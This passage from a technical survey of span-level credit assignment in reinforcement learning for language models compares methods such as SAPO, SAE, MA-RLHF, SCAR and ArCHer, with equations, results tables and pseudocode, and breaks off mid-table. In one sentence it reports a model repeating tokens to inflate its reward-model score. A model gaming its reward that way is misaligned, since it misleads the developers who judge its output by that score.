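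Gao and colleagues argue that values are easier to learn at boundaries, citing a critic loss for SAPO that is lower and steadier than VC-PPO's. The two losses are not directly comparable because the critics have different targets. VC-PPO's critic predicts $R$ itself, so even a perfect critic has an expected squared error of $V(1-V)$, or 0.25 when $V = 0.5$. SAPO's targets consist partly of the critic's own later predictions, which vary less than $R$.

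They also argue that grouping $n$ tokens divides the variance of the training target by about $n$, which is true only if the tokens' targets are nearly independent. With a single outcome reward, the targets all depend on the same $R$, so grouping them removes little noise.

### Keeping token-level baselines

*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (SAE; Gong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a critic at every token but restricts which of its predictions enter the estimate. Ordinary generalized advantage estimation is a weighted average of look-aheads to every later token. Each look-ahead compares the critic's prediction at a later token with its prediction at the current one, so the average picks up the critic's error at every later token. SAE keeps only the look-aheads that end at a boundary or at the final reward.

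This takes a small change to the usual calculation, which works backwards from the last token:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda_t \hat A_{t+1}, \qquad \lambda_t = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if the next token starts a new span,} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A new span starts at any token that the model gave a probability below 0.2. Predictions inside a span cancel out, except for the current token's own baseline $\hat V(s_t)$, so tokens in the same span can receive different credits, unlike in SAPO.

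Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. They compared SAE with GRPO and two versions of PPO, one with $\lambda = 1$ and one that raises $\lambda$ for longer responses.

| Method | Average | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.1 | 35.4 | 27.5 | 74.1 | 15.3 |
| PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 38.8 | 34.8 | 29.2 | 74.9 | 16.3 |
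| PPO, adaptive $\lambda$ | 38.9 | 35.4 | 25.4 | 78.4 | 16.3 |
| SAE | 41.0 | 38.5 | 30.2 | 77.6 | 17.6 |

GRPO's scores come from step 400, after which its training became unstable. The other scores come from step 600. SAE also beat GRPO and PPO with $\lambda = 1$ with models of 4 and 14 billion parameters, and on programming and science problems with 4-billion-parameter models.

These results are better evidence for using boundaries than SAPO's lead over PPO is. With $\lambda = 1$, the final reward already has full weight at every token, so SAE's lead of 2.2 points can't come from giving that reward more weight. The lead is modest, though, and the AIME tests have only 30 problems each.

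The researchers also checked the credits against a reference. They sampled 32 continuations from each end of randomly chosen spans and used the difference in average reward as the reference credit for every token in the span. SAE's credits correlated with this reference more strongly than those from ordinary generalized advantage estimation at any $\lambda$ they tried. SAE beat the baselines at every boundary probability threshold they tested from 0.05 to 0.9, and thresholds with better-correlated credits tended to score higher. The reference gives all tokens in a span the same credit, which may favour a span-based method.

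It is less clear why SAE works. For spans of $M$ tokens each, Gong and colleagues prove that the bias in the first token's advantage is at most

$$\alpha e^{T/\beta}\left[1 + \frac{1-\lambda}{e^{M/\beta} - \lambda}\right].$$

The proof assumes that the critic's error at token $t$ is at most $\alpha e^{(T-t)/\beta}$, a limit that tightens towards the end of the response. The 1 in the brackets comes from the baseline, which doesn't bias the policy gradient, so only the fraction matters for bias. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\beta = 100$, the fraction falls from 0.83 for single tokens to 0.03 for 100-token spans.

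This explanation is weak for two reasons. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that a critic's errors grew later in the solution, the opposite of the pattern assumed here. Although the proof covers equal-length spans, Gong and colleagues found in early experiments that such spans did not make training more sample-efficient, so the placement of the boundaries seems to matter as well as their number.

### Reading progress from the reference answer

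If the training data include a reference answer $y^*$, the language model can measure its own progress without a critic. GRPO-VPS, a variant of GRPO, computes the probability that the model gives to the reference answer at each boundary. The change across a span measures its progress:

$$q_k = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid S_k), \qquad \text{progress}_k = q_{k+1} - q_k.$$

The method uses these changes to refine GRPO's whole-response credit. This takes little compute because the model only scores a known answer. Scoring a ten-token answer at ten boundaries means processing 100 extra tokens if the model can reuse cached calculations for the prefix. Sampling nine continuations at each boundary of a 20,000-token response would mean generating about a million tokens.

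However, $q_k$ measures the chance of giving the right answer immediately, while the value measures the chance of reaching it after further reasoning. In the bird problem, the idea in line 2 raised the value from 0.50 to 0.90, but the model still had to work out when the cyclists would meet. If it had to answer at once, the probability of "80 km" might rise only from 0.05 to 0.10. At line 5, where the model writes the final multiplication, that probability might rise from 0.30 to 0.95, even though the value rises by only 0.05. The method would then give most of the credit to the arithmetic and little to the idea.

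The measure also depends on wording, since a model that usually writes "80 kilometres" may give "80 km" a low probability. It works better for short answers with a standard form than for programs or proofs, which can be correct in many ways.

### Span-level PPO for human preferences

Chat and summarization tasks usually have no correct answer to check against, so people compare pairs of responses instead. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and its score for a finished response serves as the outcome reward. Sampling continuations is still possible, but the reward model would have to score each one.

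Chai and colleagues use PPO's critic instead and treat short spans, which they call macro actions, as the actions. They apply their method, MA-RLHF, to Reddit post summarization, chat, question answering and Python programming. For programming, test results replace the reward model.

They compute each span's value by averaging the critic's predictions at all of its tokens. This is simple, but it makes the baseline depend on what the model wrote in the span, which can bias the policy gradient even with a perfect critic. They also tried using only the last token's prediction. Averaging gave higher reward-model scores, but GPT-4 rated the last-token version best for consistency and fluency.

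MA-RLHF learned faster than token-level PPO. On summaries, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with MA-RLHF scored as well after 1,700 updates as it did with PPO after 3,700. On chat, the 2B model matched PPO's 5,100-step score after 3,100 steps, and a 7B model matched PPO's 5,400-step score after 2,600. Chai and colleagues report that learning was 1.7 to 2 times faster overall, with no significant extra computation per step.

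Final scores also improved at 7B:

| Task | Measure | PPO | MA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Reward-model score | 1.90 | 2.47 |
| Chat | Reward-model score | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Question answering | Reward-model score | −0.61 | −0.56 |
| Programming | Solved in one attempt | 6.98% | 9.48% |

A model can raise its reward-model score without writing better responses. In the question-answering runs, the model began repeating tokens, which inflated its score, and the researchers stopped training early. Human judgements are therefore more informative, though they cover only 50 prompts per task. People preferred MA-RLHF's summaries to PPO's 74% of the time at 2B parameters and 69% at 7B. For chat, the figures were 52% and 56%. With 50 comparisons, the standard error is about 7 points, so the evidence is good for summaries and weak for chat.

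GPT-4 chose MA-RLHF more often at 7B, 86% of the time for summaries and 72% for chat. But GPT-4's choices matched those of the human judges on only 58% of the 2B summaries and 64% of the 7B ones.

As with SAPO, part of MA-RLHF's gain over PPO may come from applying $\lambda$ less often. Both methods used $\lambda = 0.95$, and summaries average about 35 tokens, or seven five-token spans. The last change in value therefore has a weight of 0.17 at the first token under PPO and 0.74 at the first span under MA-RLHF. A PPO run with $\lambda = 1$ would help separate this effect from any other benefit of using spans.

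Another comparison suggests that the weight on the final reward doesn't fully explain MA-RLHF's higher score. Leave-one-out REINFORCE gives every token the full reward minus a baseline, yet it scored 0.81 on summaries with the 2B model, compared with 0.83 for PPO and 1.40 for MA-RLHF. However, it also has no critic, so it differs from MA-RLHF in more than one way.

### Learning span rewards from preferences

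A critic predicts the final score but does not affect the timing of the reward. Yin and colleagues instead use only people's choices between whole responses to train a reward model that scores each span directly.

Their starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred. If the chosen response $y^w$ has score $e(y^w)$ and the rejected response $y^l$ has score $e(y^l)$, the training loss is

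$$L = -\log \sigma\big(e(y^w) - e(y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

An ordinary reward model outputs one score per response. Yin and colleagues make the score an average over spans,

$$e(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(S_k, z_k).$$

Suppose the chosen response has span rewards of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the rejected one has 0.6, −0.2 and 0.2. The averages are 1.0 and 0.2, so the predicted probability of the human's choice is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, and the loss is 0.37. Training raises all three rewards in the chosen response and lowers all three in the rejected one.

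Within a single pair, every span in a response gets the same training signal, so one comparison can't show which span people liked. The reward model has to learn that from patterns across many pairs, and its training set has about 700,000 from several sources. If direct answers to the question occur mostly in chosen responses and evasive openings mostly in rejected ones, the model gradually learns to give direct answers higher rewards. But a phrase can also get a high reward because it tends to appear alongside good content.

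Adding 1 to every span reward raises both averages by 1 and leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary. This matters during reinforcement learning because PPO maximizes the sum of the span rewards, and an extra 1 per span would reward the model for writing more spans.

Reward models usually need normalization, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. Yin and colleagues let both depend on the span's relative position $p = k/K$:

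$$r' = \frac{r - m(p)}{s(p)}, \qquad m(p) = a\log p + b, \qquad s(p) = c \log p + d.$$

They fit the four constants by linear regression on a set of existing responses. If rewards average 0.2 near the start and 1.2 near the end, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both places, a raw reward of 0.7 becomes +1 near the start and −1 near the end. The algorithm then divides each span's normalized reward equally among its tokens and runs ordinary token-level PPO.

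Position-dependent normalization made a large difference. With Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 18.9% before training, 19.6% after training without normalization and 31.1% after training with the position-dependent version. Normalizing all spans with one mean and standard deviation gave only 17.3%, so correcting the arbitrary zero point was not enough.

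With the full method, span rewards also beat whole-response and token rewards on two other models. The table shows win rates in percent, and the AlpacaEval rates are adjusted for length.

| Reward | Phi3.1-mini, AlpacaEval | Phi3.1-mini, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.5 | 16.3 | 10.4 |
| Whole response | 19.4 | 19.5 | 21.2 | 18.7 |
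| Token | 22.5 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 26.0 |
| Span | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.1 | 30.4 |

On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of ten, the Llama results were almost identical, at 7.11 for whole responses, 7.13 for tokens and 7.15 for spans.

In one of two hybrid runs with Phi3-mini, the span reward model supplied only a single average score at the end of each response. The AlpacaEval win rate was 27.2%, about the same as with an ordinary reward model (27.1%) and well below the 31.1% from separate span rewards. The gain from span rewards thus seems to come from placing rewards within the response, not from judging the whole response more accurately.

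In the other hybrid run, an ordinary reward model scored the individual spans, and the win rate fell to 14.4%, below its level before training. A reward model trained to score only complete responses may give misleading scores to partial ones.

### Dividing a preference score with Shapley values

Some methods keep an existing reward model and divide its score for the finished response among the spans. SCAR (2025), short for Shapley credit assignment rewards, does this with Shapley values, a method from economics for dividing a group's earnings among its members. A span's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the spans could be added to the response.

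Take a summary with three spans: (A) "The shop refused a refund", (B) "because the buyer had lost the receipt" and (C) "and the buyer wants advice". Suppose the reward model gives 0 to an empty summary and these scores to the possible combinations:

| A | B | C | A + B | A + C | B + C | A + B + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The combinations keep the spans in their original order in the text. Only the order in which they join changes, and each row below shows how much every span adds when it does:

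| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The averages always sum to the full score, which is 1.0 here. Scoring the summary from left to right would give A and B 0.4 each. The Shapley value gives A more because B means little without A.

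An exact calculation requires scoring every combination of spans. Three spans have eight combinations, including the empty one, but 20 have more than a million, so long responses need an approximation. For example, averaging over 100 random orders of 20 spans takes about 2,000 reward-model evaluations.

Most of these combinations are broken text, such as a reason without the statement it explains. Reward models learn from complete responses, and Yin and colleagues' failed hybrid suggests that these models' scores for fragments can be unreliable.

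Shapley credit also differs from span advantage because it compares including a span with leaving it out, while advantage compares the span with what the model would otherwise have written. A necessary but routine sentence can therefore have a high Shapley value and an advantage of zero.

Later text can change a Shapley value too. A's 0.6 is partly due to B, which makes A more useful. If the algorithm assigns the 0.6 reward at A and credits B only with rewards from B onwards, B gets no credit for making A more useful. Policy-gradient methods can normally ignore rewards that come before an action because the action doesn't affect them, but here B affects the reward at A.

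Yin and colleagues describe other sources of detailed rewards. One is a model trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. A token's reward can be the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under this model to its probability under the original model, and a span's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. Another source is a stronger language model that grades parts of the response.

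### What each method assumes

Each of these methods replaces sampling with an assumption about a trained model:

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| SAPO | The critic can tell better and worse prefixes of the same problem apart |
| SAE | The critic's predictions are most useful just before surprising tokens |
| GRPO-VPS | Being ready to give the right answer now reflects the chance of reaching it later |
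| MA-RLHF | The critic's average prediction over a span is a fair estimate of the span's value |
| Learned span rewards | Text that tends to appear in preferred responses helped to make them preferred |
| SCAR | The reward model gives sensible scores to incomplete text |

If an assumption fails, collecting more responses won't fix the credits, because the same error recurs in similar text. Training can make the error worse, since the model learns to write more of whatever the predictor overrates.

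Developers can test a predictor without sampling continuations throughout training. For example, they could take 200 prefixes, sample five next spans from each and run 256 continuations after every span. If continuations average 500 tokens, that comes to 128 million tokens, which would take a little over an hour at the top generation speed that Kazemnejad and colleagues report for a 7B model on eight GPUs. Developers should check how often the predictor picks the best of the five spans, since a predictor can have high explained variance and still rank the spans almost at random.

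## Updating the model with span-level credit

Training changes the probabilities of individual tokens, so after an algorithm estimates span advantages, from continuations or with a critic, it still has to turn them into token-level updates.

### Passing credit to the tokens

In the policy gradient, every token in a span gets the full span advantage. Gao et al. and Chai et al. both follow this rule, which gives long spans more weight in the update than short ones. The table compares it with dividing each advantage by the length of its span, using the earlier 120-token example with a correct final answer.

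| Span | Tokens | Advantage | Total weight with the full advantage on every token | Weight per token after dividing by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | +0.05 | +1.0 | +0.0025 |
| 2 | 60 | −0.30 | −18.0 | −0.0050 |
| 3 | 10 | +0.50 | +5.0 | +0.0500 |
| 4 | 30 | +0.25 | +7.5 | +0.0083 |

Under the first rule, the harmful span 2 has 3.6 times the weight of span 3, which rescued the solution. After division by length, span 3 outweighs span 2 by 0.50 to 0.30, and each token in span 3 has ten times the weight of a token in span 2. The totals overstate the influence of long spans, because near-certain tokens have almost no gradient and the other tokens' gradients partly cancel. Still, dividing by length changes the direction of the expected update unless all spans are equally long.

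*HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) divides GRPO's whole-response advantage among spans, giving more to those with higher average entropy, then splits each span's share evenly among its tokens. If a 10-token span and a 60-token span have the same average entropy, each token in the shorter span gets six times as much credit.

Dividing a reward has a different effect from dividing an advantage. Yin and colleagues split each span's learned reward evenly among its tokens. A reward of 0.6 on a six-token span becomes 0.1 per token. PPO credits a token with rewards from its own position onwards, so the first token can still receive credit for the full 0.6. The last token receives credit for only 0.1 of it, even if that token decided the whole reward. Placing the full reward on the last token avoids this problem. Yin and colleagues compared both options with repeating the full reward on every token:

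| Placement of the span reward | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Average AlpacaEval response (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split evenly | 31.1 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 2,257 |
| All at one token | 26.0 | 34.5 | 39.1 | 2,666 |
| Repeated on every token | 26.3 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 1,795 |

Repeating the reward at every token multiplies a span's total reward by its length. Yin and colleagues think this penalized long responses too heavily, because those responses tended to contain some very negative spans. The other two options are closer in overall performance than in length-adjusted score. Putting the whole reward at one token gave the same raw win rate and a better Arena-Hard score, but it produced longer responses.

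### Where to measure the change in probability

With spans, an algorithm can compute the importance ratio for each token, for each span or for the whole response. For a span of $L$ tokens with token ratios $\rho_t$, the two common choices are the product and the geometric mean:

$$\rho^{\text{prod}} = \prod_{t} \rho_t, \qquad \rho^{\text{mean}} = \Big(\prod_{t} \rho_t\Big)^{1/L}.$$

The product of the token ratios is the ratio of the span's probabilities under the new and old models, so it's the natural choice if the span is the action. But it grows quickly with length. If each of 50 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the product is $1.01^{50} = 1.64$. With a positive advantage and the usual upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio, the whole span stops contributing to the update. The geometric mean of the same token ratios is 1.01, which is well under the limit.

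The next table adds a case in which one token's probability doubles and the other 49 stay the same. The whole-response ratio is calculated for a 1,000-token response, assuming the remaining tokens' probabilities don't change.

| Ratio | 50 tokens rise by 1% | One token doubles | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | 1.01, nothing clipped | 2 for that token, which is clipped | 1.2 |
| Product over the span | 1.64, span clipped | 2, span clipped | 1.2 |
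| Mean over the span | 1.01, nothing clipped | 1.014, nothing clipped | 1.2 |
| Mean over the response | 1.0005, response clipped | 1.0007, response clipped | 1.0004 |

The clipping limit should be chosen for the type of probability ratio being clipped. With a limit of 1.2 on the geometric mean of the token ratios, a 50-token span can become about 9,100 times as likely before clipping starts.

Chai and colleagues define MA-RLHF with the product of the token ratios in a span and a clipping range of 0.2, but the code in their appendix clips each token's own ratio and shares only the advantage across the span. If their experiments used that code, they didn't test the product.

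Gao and colleagues use the geometric mean in SAPO. It is a biased correction. If the average log-ratio in the span is $\mu$, the product is $e^{L\mu}$ and the mean is $e^{\mu}$, and they show that

$$|e^{L\mu} - e^{\mu}| \le (L-1)\,|\mu|\,e^{L|\mu|}.$$

In the 50-token case, the gap is 0.63 and the bound is 0.80. The mean therefore gives the span about 61% of the weight the unclipped product would. The bound grows exponentially with length, but SAPO's spans average only about 3.3 tokens, and at that length a 1% rise per token produces a gap of about 0.02.

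SAPO's results improved when its 7-billion-parameter model used the span mean instead of token ratios:

| Ratio | Geo3K | LogicVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | 47.92 | 44.07 | 43.91 |
| Mean over the span | 52.75 | 47.30 | 45.81 |

These gains are surprisingly large for such short spans. SAPO sums its objective over tokens, so both versions make the same update when all ratios equal 1, as they do at the start of each batch. Gao and colleagues split each batch into four mini-batches, so the ratios start to differ only at the second update. Sampling error could account for part of the gain, since a score on LogicVista's roughly 450 questions has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The paper also doesn't list the clipping range among its training settings, which makes the result hard to explain.

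### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO), use the geometric mean of the token ratios over the whole response. They argue that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward, and that a ratio based on a single sampled token adds noise instead of correcting for drift. GSPO clips the response's ratio when it is more than 0.0003 below 1 or 0.0004 above it. In their tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO but reached better scores with the same compute.

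The strongest evidence for averaging in "Group Sequence Policy Optimization" (GSPO) comes from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, called experts. In the model tested, each update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same response, which made individual token ratios swing widely. GRPO trained properly only when the researchers forced the model to reuse the old experts, while GSPO didn't need this. Averaging over a span should also help, but less for short spans. If the noise is independent across tokens, averaging over 50 tokens reduces it about sevenfold, and over three tokens less than twofold.

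GSPO is still used, for example as the basis for training search agents in *Glasseek* (2026). *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that giving all tokens the same ratio obscures their individual credit. Zheng and colleagues offer a variant, GSPO-token, that keeps the whole-response ratio but lets each token have its own advantage, so an algorithm could use it with span advantages.

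That combination causes two problems, because one response can contain both helpful and harmful spans. First, if training makes half the tokens 5% more likely and the other half 4.8% less likely, the whole-response mean is still 1.00, so clipping limits neither change. Second, clipping blocks only updates that would push the ratio further out of range. If the mean exceeds the upper limit, spans with positive advantages stop contributing to the update, while those with negative advantages still contribute. In the four-span example, the model would then train only on the mistake in span 2. Computing a ratio for each span avoids both problems.

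Two studies used span ratios but kept a whole-response advantage, so their results don't depend on span-level value estimates. In *SSPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split responses at line breaks and replaced GSPO's ratio with span means. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 44.4% to 45.5%, but almost all of the gain came from about four extra correct answers on one 83-question test. They also report that GSPO clipped almost nothing in their runs because averaging hid extreme tokens. That conflicts with Zheng and colleagues' finding, but a wider clipping range could explain the difference.

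HISPO matched or beat the accuracy of GRPO, GSPO and a third method on five of six benchmarks with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. HISPO also changes how much weight each span gets, and its responses grew from about 650 tokens to more than 1,100. Lai-Dang and Shin caution that their training measurements don't prove that the spans caused the improvement.

None of these ratios is an exact correction for a span in the middle of a response. Even the product over a span leaves out how likely the updated model is to reach the prefix before it. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that the exact correction for a token-level advantage is the product of all the ratios from the start of the response up to that token. A span advantage depends on the whole span, so the product would have to run to the span's end.

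This product gets noisier with every token. If token log-ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.5 after 2,500 tokens, so a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the product by about 1.65. Zhang and colleagues therefore widen the clipping range in proportion to the square root of the token's position. Their method scored higher on average than GRPO and GSPO at two model sizes on mathematics problems solved with Python, though it gave every token in a response the same advantage.

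### Updating only some tokens

Guo and colleagues give the span advantage only to tokens that had a probability below 0.9 when the model sampled them. They reason that these tokens cause most of the change in value. Their mask is

$$M_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t) < 0.9, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and it multiplies each token's term in the clipped objective. The table shows its effect on GSM8K accuracy with a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

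| Method | All tokens | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| SPO-chain | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |

When both methods use the mask, SPO's lead over GRPO shrinks from 9.3 points to 3.1.

The mask also biases the gradient. At a prefix $s$, the expected contribution of the next token is

$$\sum_v \pi(v \mid s)\, A(v)\, \nabla \log \pi(v \mid s) = \sum_v A(v)\, \nabla \pi(v \mid s),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. As with any baseline, adding a constant to every $A(v)$ changes nothing, because the gradients $\nabla \pi(v \mid s)$ sum to zero. A mask that depends only on the prefix keeps or removes this entire sum, so every term it keeps is unbiased. A mask that depends on the sampled token keeps only part of the sum. The remaining gradients no longer cancel, and the choice of baseline starts to matter.

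Suppose the prompt has a value of 0.50, and at some later prefix the model chooses between two tokens. The common one has probability $p = 0.95$ and leads to a value of 0.80. The rare one leads to 0.60. If credit is the reward minus the prompt's value, the tokens get +0.30 and +0.10 on average. Raising $p$ lowers the rare token's probability by the same amount, so the full gradient is

$$0.30\,\nabla p - 0.10\,\nabla p = +0.20\,\nabla p,$$

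which correctly favours the common token. Guo and colleagues' mask removes the first term and leaves $-0.10\,\nabla p$. Training then makes the worse token more likely.

Using the value at this prefix, 0.79, as the baseline nearly removes the bias. The tokens then have advantages of +0.01 and −0.19. The full gradient is still $+0.20\,\nabla p$, and the masked gradient is $+0.19\,\nabla p$. Span advantages use the value at the start of the span as their baseline, which is usually closer to the value at the current token than the prompt's value is, so the bias should usually be smaller than in GRPO.

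Yet GRPO gained more from the mask. Guo and colleagues suggest that masking reduces overfitting. In their ordinary GRPO runs, training accuracy kept rising while the number of distinct responses fell and validation accuracy levelled off. The bias itself may help, because the masked update does not make near-certain tokens in successful responses even more likely.

An unbiased alternative, the prefix-only mask, keeps a position only if the model's most likely token has a probability below 0.9. The two masks differ only where one token has a probability of at least 0.9 and the model samples another. This happens in the bird problem, where the model wrote the false sum "20" although the correct "30" had a probability of 0.92. The prefix-only mask would skip this mistake. Raising its threshold to 0.95 would include it, along with many more routine tokens.

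### Normalization and filtering

GRPO and SAPO average the objective over each response's tokens before averaging over responses. A token in a 200-token response then has nine times the weight of one in an 1,800-token response, which reduces the per-token penalty for long failed responses. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so all tokens have equal weight. This is closer to the policy gradient, which is a sum over tokens.

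Dividing advantages by their standard deviation can exaggerate small differences. Suppose five of six alternative spans have an estimated value of 1, and the sixth has a value of 5/6 because one of its six completions failed. After the division, the sixth span's advantage is −2.24, the same as if all six of its completions had failed. Guo and colleagues tried SPO-tree with and without this division and found similar accuracy, slightly better without it.

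Guo and colleagues also drop spans whose estimated advantage is zero. These spans add nothing to the policy gradient, so removing them reduces computation without biasing the gradient. But they divide the objective by the number of tokens that remain after filtering and masking. If only a fifth remain, each counts five times as much as it would in an average over all tokens, and this factor changes during training. Dropping a span also removes its penalty for drifting from the original model.

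### One training step

This version uses the geometric mean over each span and an optional prefix-only mask. It divides by the token count from before filtering, so a token's weight doesn't depend on how many others are dropped.

```
old = frozen copy of the model

for each prompt in the batch:
    sample responses from old
    for each response:
        cut it into spans 1..K with a rule that uses only earlier text
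        for k = 1..K:
            V[k] = estimated value at the start of span k
        V[K+1] = outcome reward
        for k = 1..K:
            A[k] = V[k+1] - V[k]
        for each token t:
            logp_old[t] = log-probability of t under old
            keep[t] = (probability of old's top token at t) < threshold

split the responses into mini-batches
for each mini-batch:
    N = number of tokens in the mini-batch
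    objective = 0
    for each span k with A[k] != 0:
        r = exp(average of logp_new[t] - logp_old[t] over span k)
        for each token t in span k with keep[t]:
            w = stop_gradient(r)
                * exp(logp_new[t] - stop_gradient(logp_new[t]))
            objective += min(w * A[k],
                             clip(w, 1 - eps, 1 + eps) * A[k]) / N
    update the model to increase objective

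if the values come from a critic:
    train the critic on the prefixes at span boundaries
```

The definition of `w` adapts a technique from GSPO-token. The exponential always equals 1, so `w` has the same value as the span ratio, but its gradient comes only from token `t`. Without this step, the gradient of the span mean would also update tokens that the mask should exclude.

Several mistakes in these choices produce recognizable symptoms:

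| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios differ from 1 before the first update | The generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities | Recompute the old probabilities with the training software |
| Most long spans are clipped after one or two updates | The ratio is a product over many tokens | Plot the clipped share against span length |
| Almost nothing is clipped, but training is unstable | Averaging hides large changes in single tokens, or the limit is too loose | Record the largest token ratio in each span |
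| Responses suddenly become much shorter | The code repeats a span's reward on every token | Confirm that token rewards sum to the span reward |
| Update sizes change as more prompts become easy | The denominator excludes spans with zero advantage | Record the denominator and the share of spans dropped |
| Rare tokens become more common where they lower success | The mask depends on the sampled token and the baseline is poor | Compare masked and unmasked gradients on the same batch |

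## Using turns and tool calls as decision steps in agents

Tool calls already divide an agent's output into steps. The model writes until it makes a tool call, such as a search query or a few lines of code, then stops while a program runs it. The result, called an observation, is added to the prefix, and the model resumes writing. Each tool call therefore marks a step boundary without any rule about line breaks or entropy. The chance of success can also change sharply at these boundaries, because the observation may contain a fact the model needed or an error message.

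### How tools change the decision process

If $o_k$ is the observation that follows span $k$, the next state is

$$S_{k+1} = (S_k, z_k, o_k).$$

The model doesn't write the observation $o_k$, and the same command can return different results. A request may time out, or a web page may have changed since the last visit. The change in value across a span then reflects both the quality of the action and chance variation in the observation.

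Suppose the chance of success is 0.50 before a search. It rises to 0.80 if the search works and falls to 0.30 if the search times out, which happens one time in ten. The true advantage of the query is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 − 0.50 = +0.25, but a single run credits the query with either +0.30 or −0.20. These credits average to the true advantage, so the gradient stays unbiased, but the tool's randomness adds noise that plain text generation doesn't have.

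The visible text may also omit part of the state. Zhang points out that an agent sees the results of a database query but not the database. Similarly, it sees a folder's contents only after listing them. The value of a prefix is then an average over the possible hidden states, and an action that turns out badly may still have been the best choice given what the agent could see.

Finally, tool output has to stay out of the update. The log-probability of a whole run is

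$$\sum_k \log \pi_\theta(z_k \mid S_k) + \sum_k \log P_{\text{env}}(o_k \mid S_k, z_k),$$

and only the first sum depends on the model's weights. Training code therefore keeps observations in the prefix but masks them, so they receive no credit and have no importance ratio. Without the mask, every successful run would train the model to write search results itself.

### ArCHer: a critic for turns, a policy for tokens

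Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, were early to combine whole turns with token-level training. Their critic has two parts. $Q(S, z)$ predicts the future reward after the model writes turn $z$ in state $S$, and $V(S)$ predicts it before the model writes anything. They minimize the average of two squared errors:

$$\big(Q(S,z) - r - \gamma \bar V(S')\big)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \big(V(S) - \bar Q(S, z')\big)^2,$$

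where $r$ is the reward for the turn, $S'$ is the next state, $z'$ is a new turn sampled from the current model, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the critic. Every token in a turn then gets the credit $Q(S,z) - V(S)$.

Because $Q$ predicts the reward before the observation arrives, it averages over the tool's possible responses. In the time-out example, an accurate $Q$ gives the query +0.25 every time. The critic can also learn from old runs, which PPO discards, and the model can train on new turns scored by the critic without calling the environment.

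The main experiments used GPT-2, a model with about 100 million parameters, on five tasks, including a detective game, guessing games and WebShop, a simulated online store. In Twenty Questions, the agent loses a point for every turn that doesn't end in the right word. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. ArCHer outperformed the other methods on every task except the detective game, where it tied with the best of them.

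The hundredfold saving combines any benefit of turn-level credit with that of data reuse, since ArCHer reuses old data and PPO does not. Reuse clearly mattered, because training became unstable when Zhou and colleagues kept only the latest 48 runs. They also give a theoretical reason to prefer turns. For turns of up to $L$ tokens, the worst-case error bound is larger by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ for a token-level critic than for a turn-level one. With 64 tokens and $\gamma = 0.95$, that factor is 7.6.

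### GiGPO: comparing actions taken from the same state

Agents often return to the same web page or room. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repeats to compare actions without a critic or extra continuations. Their method, GiGPO, works as follows:

1. Sample eight runs of the same task from the same starting state.
2. Give each run $i$ its usual GRPO advantage, $A_i^{\text{run}}$.
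3. Collect all the actions that any run took from the same environment state.
4. Compare the discounted rewards that followed those actions.

If $R_{i,t}$ is the discounted reward after step $t$ of run $i$, the credit for that step is

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{run}} + \frac{R_{i,t} - \text{mean}(R \text{ in the same state})}{F},$$

where $F$ is either the group's standard deviation or 1.

In an example from the paper, one run opens the wrong item on a page of search results, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. Another run clicks "Next Page" from the same results and fails. With a discount of 0.9 per step and $F = 1$, the state-level credits are:

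| Action on the results page | Steps before the purchase | Discounted reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
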